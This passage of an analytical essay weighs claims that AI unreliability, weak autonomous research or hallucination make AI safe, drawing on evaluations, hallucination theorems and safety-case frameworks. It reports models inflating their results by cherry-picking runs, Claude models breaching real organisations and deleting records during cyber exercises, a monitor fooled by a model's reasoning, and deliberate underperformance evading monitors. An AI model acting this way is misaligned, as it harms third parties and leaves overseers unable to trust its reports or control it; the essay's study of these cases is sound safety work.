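In *Don't Worry*, Sandberg compares the dismissal of nuclear chain reactions with the argument that AI is "not reliable enough to self-improve", so that "the chain reaction runs down". He adds sarcastically that surely nobody can make an "AI moderator" or find "AI plutonium".

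The argument he is mocking has some force. Suppose a model does 99 per cent of steps correctly and a single mistake ruins the project. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the model fixes them, the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent.

| Set-up | Errors left per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps with a 50 per cent chance of success |
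|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 37% | 69 |
| The check catches nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| The same check, but it misses half of all errors completely because it shares the model's blind spots | 0.55% | 58% | 126 |

The check does roughly what the moderator does. It leaves the model's basic error rate unchanged but makes projects ten times as long feasible. The last row shows why the check must be independent of the model. A model that misinterprets a problem may misinterpret it again when reviewing its own work, whereas a test suite or a proof checker would not repeat that error.

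The length of task at which models succeed half the time has grown from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. These figures, cited in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and measures each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. If errors occurred at a constant rate, as in the table, models would now make about 1,440 times fewer uncorrected errors for each hour of human work. Real errors do not follow such a simple rule, but an argument based on how reliable models were in 2022 is now much weaker.

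The comparison with uranium is weak in other respects. Physicists could define and measure the multiplication factor, but AI research has no agreed equivalent. Unlike a fission chain that dies out, a failed research project can leave useful code and results for the next one. People can also restart the research whenever it stops. In the example without a check, each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of success, so ten independent attempts have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one success. But that helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which in much of AI research is harder than carrying out the steps.

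### Research by AI systems working alone

Recent tests of the third claim show that AI systems still do poorly at carrying out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers chose a training technique that humans had recently invented, called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They picked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and told it to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method.

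Neither technique came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown, the researchers put the figure at 15 per cent, and Sol seems to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also overstated their success by repeating almost identical training runs and reporting the best results, although their own notes indicated that this would inflate their scores. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of ten runs will on average look about 1.5 points better than the method really is. Anyone who relied on the models' reports would have thought the models had succeeded, so those reports could not replace the independent check in the worked example.

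Epoch AI then made the task easier. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain obstacles.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used more open-ended questions. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 to cover running it, and further money for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. One of Claude's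 papers got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, needing technical help only to fix one software bug. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Their problem was instead poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected their most ambitious ideas on the basis of small, weak experiments, and both left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

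The agents also had access to AI reviewers, and the one they ran themselves never recommended accepting a draft in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used for training, much as the answer key was for R1-Zero. But both papers were bad, so the researchers could not tell whether the reviewer could recognise a good paper or would reject everything.

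The sample was small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and came with their own views about how to answer the questions. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one set of tools caused them.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published on 2 December, reports results from a broader test by the company Scale AI. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, each with a working baseline and a hidden final test. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the model closes. For example, if the baseline solves 11 per cent of problems and the model solves 74 per cent, the model has closed 63 of the 89 remaining points and scores 71 per cent.

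The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 per cent. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a perfect result is sometimes impossible and the scale does not show how well a human expert would do in the same time. The models also had at most 12 hours on one powerful chip, which favours small improvements over deep ones. But the low pre-training scores agree with the other tests, and Yi and Gosai saw some of the same failures, such as stopping early and testing the wrong ideas.

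Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's latest update on AI capabilities, includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models have advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much research cannot be checked that way.

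### Research by people using AI

All these tests measured what AI systems can do by themselves. An AI system that cannot finish a project alone may still help a researcher finish it sooner, and faster progress is enough to bring dangerous systems closer. The claim that AI cannot do research without people could therefore be true and still fail the relevance condition.

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring this effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version to avoid helping competitors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.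 METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

The estimate is much less certain than the interval suggests. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The index covers well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. Outsiders cannot check the evidence that METR considered most informative, much as readers of *Scientific American* in 1940 could not see the secret results on graphite.

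A smaller METR study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by Bravansky and Mahamud, is easier to check but answers a narrower question. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training program, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models rather than comparing AI with no AI.

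### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The sceptics' best argument is that rapid growth usually slows down, which does not depend on what today's models get wrong. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but for this reason he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were far beyond us. For example, a 1960 model based on the rapid growth of the world's population at the time predicted an infinite population by 2026.

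One of Thorstad's reasons is that researchers find the easy ideas first. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on research, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research by 2014 as it had in 1971. Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not change it.

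Diminishing returns do slow progress, but whether they stop an acceleration depends on how strong they are. Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability takes *m* times as much research as the one before. After each doubling, the AI researchers also work twice as fast, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × m ÷ 2

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *m* is 1.5, the next takes 9 months, the one after that takes less than 7, and the times keep shrinking. If *m* is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months. Both cases have diminishing returns, but progress slows only if *m* is above 2.

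Thorstad's figures for chips put *m* at about 1.14 in that field. Research rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. The doublings would have sped up if having twice as many transistors had also doubled the research done on chips, but it did not, as Thorstad also points out. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Nobody outside the AI companies has a good estimate of *m* for AI research.

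Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In AI research, an obvious candidate for the last tenth is experiments, which need chips that researchers cannot make by thinking faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes this into account when working out what METR's estimate implies. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important, then:

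rate of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power)

Multiplying researchers' work by four therefore only doubles the rate of discovery. In the example of successive doublings, the same formula lowers the threshold for *m* from 2 to about 1.4 if computing power stays fixed. Cotra estimates that AI must speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to double overall progress, partly because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. On this estimate, most of the speed-up doesn't reach overall progress, so the best current evidence that AI accelerates AI research is also evidence of strong bottlenecks.

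The amount of code that researchers produce is an even less direct guide. Anthropic's engineers now produce about eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled two possible explanations, though some colleagues disagree with Kwa. Researchers may write code enormously faster and spend most of the time saved on other work that limits their progress. Or the speed-up may be smaller, and researchers may spend much of the time saved writing more code. We cannot tell which from the total amount of code, and the consequences for progress are very different.

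According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, and finding no bottleneck at twice the old speed is weak evidence about what would happen at twenty times the old speed.

Thorstad's argument is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, but not to drop precautions. He does not claim that such growth is impossible, and he allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He argues against predictions of growth that leaves machines as far above people as people are above mice, but much less growth than that could do serious harm. Even if a strict bottleneck limited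 the speed-up to tenfold, researchers could make ten years of progress in one.

### What would count as a lasting limit

Sceptics also complain that the worry about AI is unfalsifiable. When a model fails a test, people who worry say "not yet", and when a later model passes, they count it as evidence of danger, so no result could count against the risk. The complaint is justified whenever someone says that conditions might change without saying which conditions, or what result would change their mind.

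Present limits should count as evidence of permanent ones, and more so the longer they last. Suppose we think a limitation is equally likely to be permanent or temporary, and that a temporary one would have a 50 per cent chance of being overcome in each year of serious effort. If the limitation survives one year, the probability that it is permanent rises from 50 to 67 per cent. After three years it is 89 per cent, and after five it is 97 per cent. These numbers are invented, but in any real case only years of serious effort should count, because a year in which nobody tried to overcome the limitation is almost no evidence of whether it is permanent.

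By this standard, the evidence for a lasting limit on AI research is still weak. The models in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues were only months old. Models have quickly overcome some related limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 models could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of the published papers in one test, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. On RSI Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, scored 29.7 per cent.

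Researchers can learn more about a limitation by removing a suspected cause and seeing whether the limitation remains. Epoch AI did this by testing models that already knew the winning idea. The models failed to match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. If future models still failed with the idea, far more computing power, better tools and training on similar projects, a fundamental limitation would be one of the few explanations left.

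Measurements inside AI companies could also be evidence of a lasting limit. If AI sped up researchers' work a hundredfold and overall progress stayed at twice its old rate, that would be strong evidence of a bottleneck. A value of *m* that rose well above 2 and stayed there as developers tried new approaches would also be strong evidence. Limits based on physics are firmer but usually narrower. If a calculation already uses 90 per cent of a chip's maximum speed, no rewriting can make it more than 11 per cent faster on that chip.

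People who expect rapid self-improvement should accept the same discipline. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year of November 2026. If that year passes and progress at Anthropic is still only about twice as fast as before, the extrapolation will have failed. If the pre-training scores stay near 6 per cent for several years while developers work hard to raise them and scores on the other tasks climb, sceptics will have a much stronger case than they have now.

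## The claim that AI will always hallucinate

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with no sign of doubt, which researchers call *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Some researchers have proved that certain kinds of AI error can never be eliminated. Their proofs would show that AI can never be a serious danger only if serious harm required a system that never makes a mistake. With chain reactions and self-improvement, the main question was whether the limitation would last. Some version of this one probably will, so the main question here is whether it would prevent the harm.

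### A truth chosen to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination broadly, as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. They use a *diagonal argument*, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
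|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The last row reverses the answers in bold. If that row gives the correct answers, model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same method works for an endless list of models and questions. More training doesn't help, because each stage of a model's training gets its own row. If answers can be any text, the correct answer to each new question can differ from the answers of every model listed so far, so that every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

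This proof covers any computer program, whatever its design, so engineers cannot avoid its conclusion by building a better neural network. But the proof defines the correct answers so that they differ from the models' answers. It therefore shows that every model would be wrong under some possible set of facts, which need not be the facts of our world. Xu and colleagues infer that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is part of the real one, but that conclusion does not follow from the diagonal argument alone.

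They also give examples that do apply to our world. One is the task of listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. When *n* is 100, there are about 10³⁰ strings, so no model or person could finish the list.

The theorem also assumes that the model learns the truth only from examples of questions with their answers, and that it must eventually answer a question not among them. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that their general theorem does not apply to a model that can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database.

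Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare in practice. A model that failed only on questions longer than a billion words would be wrong on infinitely many questions, but nobody would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply to the diagonal argument.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a result that gives an error rate, but for a narrower class of models. The result applies to *base models*, which have only been through pre-training, where a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Such models tend to be *calibrated*, meaning that their probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she predicts a 30 per cent chance. A calibrated language model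 produces each kind of statement about as often as people write it.

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule, such as a person's birthday or what they had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. What fraction of the next birthday statements people write will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text?

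We can estimate the share of new statements that will be about birthdays missing from the collection by removing one statement at random and checking whether the same birthday appears anywhere else. In 20 per cent of cases it does not, so about 20 per cent of new statements should be about missing birthdays. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

A calibrated model imitates this pattern too, so about 20 per cent of its statements about birthdays concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. It can only guess the date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong:

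hallucination rate ≈ 0.20 × 364 ÷ 365 ≈ 19.9 per cent

In general, the theorem puts the rate at no less than:

share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as the number of possible false statements increases. The miscalibration term matters more, because a model can hallucinate less if it stops matching the frequencies in its training text. Developers usually train models further after pre-training, which reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn against reading their theorem as a proof that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear several times, such as the titles of books, or about arithmetic, which follows rules.

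### Saying "I don't know"

Suppose someone asks two models for 1,000 birthdays, and both have learned 800 of them. One model always guesses the birthdays it hasn't learned, and the other declines to give them.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if only right answers count | Score if each wrong answer also costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | about 800.5 | about 199.5 | 0 | about 800.5 | about −995 |
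| Declines when it doesn't know | 800 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 800 |

The second model has no more information than the first but never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it no longer produces birthdays as often as people write them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else.

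Such a program would be of little use. A useful model has to detect which of its answers are unreliable, and nobody has proved that a model can do this perfectly. But researchers have found that a model's internal activity, and differences between its answers to related questions, help predict whether an answer is right.

The table also shows why developers have not trained models to stop guessing. On a test that counts only right answers, the guesser does slightly better. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess.

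Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction *t* confident, and subtracting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *t* is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores, on average:

p − 9 × (1 − p)

This is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.9, so a model that is 75 per cent sure does better by declining.

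Some hallucinations are not caused by missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its chain of thought and correctly answered 1. In this case, using the same kind of neural network differently removed the error.

### How often current models guess

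The company Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. The company defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

The rate is how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer, so a rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half of the model's statements are false.

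In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent.

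Some of these rates can be converted into shares of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent correctly and guessed wrongly on 11 per cent of the remaining 42 per cent, so about 5 per cent of all its responses were false. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 can be calculated from its overall score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
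|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |

Of these three models, Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly and also gives the most false answers. A model can have a low hallucination rate while answering very few questions correctly, since one that declined every question would score zero. Artificial Analysis' undated *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

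Developers have changed these rates quickly. In November 2025 the lowest rate was just under 30 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high. Less than a year later, a Google model had a rate of 4 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October 2026, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the revision can hardly explain the whole drop, since other leading models still guess wrongly half the time on the new version. Progress has not been steady, though. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did, and Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more than Gemini 4 Argon.

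### Would permanent error make AI safe?

Even if AI systems will always hallucinate to some extent, they could still be dangerous. Sandberg argues in *Don't Worry* that people hallucinate too, in the sense that the same results apply to them, and people are clearly dangerous. Every war, fraud and terrorist attack in history was carried out by people who held some false beliefs, so causing harm doesn't require freedom from error. Concluding that AI is safe because it will always hallucinate is therefore another version of the harmless supernova fallacy.

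Sandberg's claim that the results apply equally to people is true of the diagonal argument if a computer could in principle reproduce a person's answers. It is less true of the theorem about birthdays, because a person who has never heard a stranger's birthday normally says so, although students do bluff in exams, as Kalai and colleagues note. Sandberg's reply works even if the theorems don't apply to people, since people make mistakes and can still do great harm.

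Kalai and Vempala would expect even an ideal superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were to predict text accurately. A proof that a model must hallucinate therefore sets no upper limit on its abilities, which further weakens the argument for safety. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has the highest hallucination rate of the leading models above but is second in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking.

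Xu and colleagues themselves drew the opposite conclusion from their theorem. They wrote that because hallucination is inevitable, research on the safety of language models is urgent, and these models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as human control.

Sandberg's comparison shows that a system can make mistakes and still be dangerous, but it does not show that a system with a particular error rate is as dangerous as a person. Many would-be criminals fail because they make mistakes, and a machine that made far more mistakes might fail almost every time.

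### Errors that defeat a plan

The best case for reassurance starts from the fact that errors compound, so even a small error rate can ruin a long project if nothing catches the mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that one error can also cause others. After giving a wrong answer, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often defended it with further false claims. A model that misjudges something early in a plan may therefore build the rest of the plan on the mistake.

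Hallucination does lower some risks, especially those from plans that are long, need every step to succeed, give little feedback and allow only one attempt. For example, if an AI system tried to deceive its developers for months, a single false belief about what they were monitoring might expose it. Someone who relied on a model to design a weapon but couldn't test the parts would have a similar problem.

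Hallucination lowers other risks much less. A model that writes harmful software can run it and try again if it fails. A person using a model can correct its mistakes. Some harms need only a low success rate. If a model sends a million fraudulent messages and one in 1,000 works, there are 1,000 victims.

Models can also catch many of their own mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of them as wrong and GPT-4 87 per cent. This suggests that the models often had the knowledge to avoid the error, though whether checking claims this way helps in practice depends on how many true claims the models would also reject.

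Compounding errors would permanently prevent long plans from succeeding only if the errors stayed frequent and occurred in steps the plans depend on. The diagonal argument shows only that a model is wrong somewhere, possibly on a question that no plan would involve. The theorem about rare facts does give an error rate, but only for base models working from memory, and a model can look up a rare fact it needs. Artificial Analysis has measured high rates in some current models, but those rates can fall to 4 per cent within a year.

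AI may always make some errors, but that is not relevant to most risks. Errors frequent enough to defeat long plans would be relevant to some of them, but nobody has shown that errors will always stay that frequent.

### Harm that comes from the error itself

Hallucination can also cause harm directly. A court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases a model had invented, and an airline had to take responsibility for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. In cases like these, proving that models will always make errors also proves that the danger is permanent.

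More serious examples came to light in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and analysed the first three in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but configuration errors had given them access.

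The models made different mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, partly because the company shared the fictional target's name. It then downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records.

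These were false conclusions about a situation rather than invented facts, so they were not hallucinations in the narrowest sense. But as with hallucinations, the models accepted falsehoods with too little doubt. The errors also resemble what Zhang and colleagues found, because when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

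Error was only part of the cause. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but later also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. When its researchers changed the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The role of error is clearer for Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often once the researchers added signs that it had no authorisation. The internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the internet was real, but carried on in most reruns.

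The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the false beliefs did not make them break down. Mythos 5 sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. A mistake about how a computer system works can make an attack fail, but mistakenly believing that the system isn't real, or that the attack is allowed, leaves the attack just as effective and removes a reason to stop.

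Such mistakes can also make safeguards fail. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

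## Inability arguments in AI developers' safety decisions

AI developers also make impossibility claims when they decide whether to release a model. If a model fails every test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer may release it without the protections that a more capable model would need. Harrington similarly inferred safety from a failed experiment, but a developer can state the premises and set a date when the conclusion expires.

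*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Several British industries already use safety cases. The paper illustrates the kinds of argument a safety case can contain with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be in jail (control), may never steal (trustworthiness), or may be an infant who can't walk yet (inability). The head of the security service may also vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). An *inability argument* claims that an AI system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. The argument has to hold even if someone removes every restriction on the system.

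### The premises of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six premises. They do not discuss Sandberg's conditions, but the premises match them fairly well.

| Premise | Condition it supports |
|---|---|
| Testers have identified the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm | Relevance |
| None of these plans would work with a system that fails certain safer *proxy tasks* | Relevance |
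| The system fails the proxy tasks, even after further training on them | Smooth extension, for this one change |
| The training brings out whatever ability the system has | Smooth extension, for other ways of using it |
| The inability lasts throughout the period of use | Fixed conditions or smooth extension |
| The testers are about as good at finding harmful plans as real attackers and the system itself | Relevance |

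Testers use proxy tasks because testing the harm directly would be dangerous. To test whether a chatbot could guide terrorists through making a bioweapon, they might check whether it can answer more than half the questions on a related quiz correctly. To test whether a system could support itself on the internet and accumulate money, they might check whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. A proxy task is relevant only if the harm requires the ability to do it. The quiz may not meet this condition, because a model could miss half the questions and still correctly answer the ones needed to make a particular weapon.

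The third premise includes the observation that the system failed. To learn whether the system would still fail after a change, testers can do the tasks themselves and train the system on their solutions. Clymer and colleagues consider this the best current method, but they list several ways it can miss an ability. The system may have its own method that differs from the examples. The training may go wrong, or its examples may be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training to hide what it can do.

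A developer needs to address separately each change that could happen while the system is in use. For example, a system that keeps learning might pick up the missing steps for a weapon from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The developer could switch off the learning, which holds that condition fixed, or show that the system is so far from being able to help build a weapon that the conversations would not be enough, which is smooth extension.

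The conclusion is limited in time because a safety case covers a *deployment window*, after which the developer must make the case again. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the case should show that the probability of a catastrophe in that window is below some threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. This supports a claim about the whole window rather than just the present, but it falls far short of showing that the risk is permanently absent. If the developer makes a sound case for 20 windows in a row, each with a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is still about 2 per cent. Clymer and colleagues also expect inability arguments to stop working as AI improves. A system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list.

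### Why a failed test can understate ability

A low score may reflect how the testers used the model. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, and its effects can be large. Anthropic reported an example in the April 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and safety measures) for Claude Mythos Preview. On a task to make a piece of code run faster, the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With an experimental scaffold, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled work and a 300-fold speed-up with forty hours, so changing the scaffold took the same model from below the eight-hour mark to above the forty-hour mark.

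Testers can also miss a rare success by making too few attempts. If a model fails *n* times in a row, the highest success rate that still fits the result reasonably well is about:

3 ÷ n

If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a run of *n* failures would have less than a 5 per cent chance. After 300 failures, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, and it takes about 3,000 failures to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. Even a rate that low can be enough for an attacker who makes many attempts.

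Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 known flaws in the web browser Firefox and asked it to develop *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to take control of a system. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. If a model succeeds twice in 300 attempts on average, a tester who stops after ten attempts has a 94 per cent chance of seeing no success.

Anthropic later turned this task into a formal test. When it removed the two flaws that were easiest to exploit, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. After reading a few of the records, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet recognised the two flaws as promising but could not make them work. Without them, it explored the others and had more success. Its score on the original test therefore understated its ability, and repeating that test would not have revealed this.

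Some failures come from limits the testers set. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was still improving on simulated network attacks when it reached their limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic therefore treats their results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. The testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result is not evidence that it hides its abilities on its own initiative. But if monitors cannot detect deliberate failure, they cannot confirm that a bad score reflects the model's real ability.

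Developers and users also find better ways to use a model after its release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) compares the gains from such improvements with the gains from using more computing power in training. For example, if a model with a new tool does as well as one trained with five times the computing power, the tool counts as a fivefold increase. The two results for Opus 4.6 are a recent example of a large gain without retraining. Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Only one thought it already could, but four gave it a 50 per cent chance after three more months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspects that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

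### Releasing the weights

A developer that keeps a model's weights, the numbers set in training, on its own computers can monitor how people use the model and withdraw it if someone discovers a dangerous use. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Other people can train the model to give it new abilities, remove its safeguards, and connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it.

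An inability argument for a published model therefore cannot rely on fixed conditions. It needs smooth extension for every change anyone might make, over an unlimited period of use. Clymer and colleagues accept that some models are weak enough for such an argument. They consider OpenAI's early GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for instance, but say that developers must demonstrate a large margin of safety because later improvements are hard to rule out.

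Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy a terabyte, which gives the company time to notice.

AI developers are the people most likely to remove a limitation that a safety argument relies on, since their business is to overcome their models' limitations. A forum post from late 2023, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, describes a hypothetical researcher who correctly concludes that current models are safe because they cannot plan in secret. The researcher later finds a small design change that makes models more capable, but does not notice that it also removes this limitation, and so continues to believe that AI is safe.

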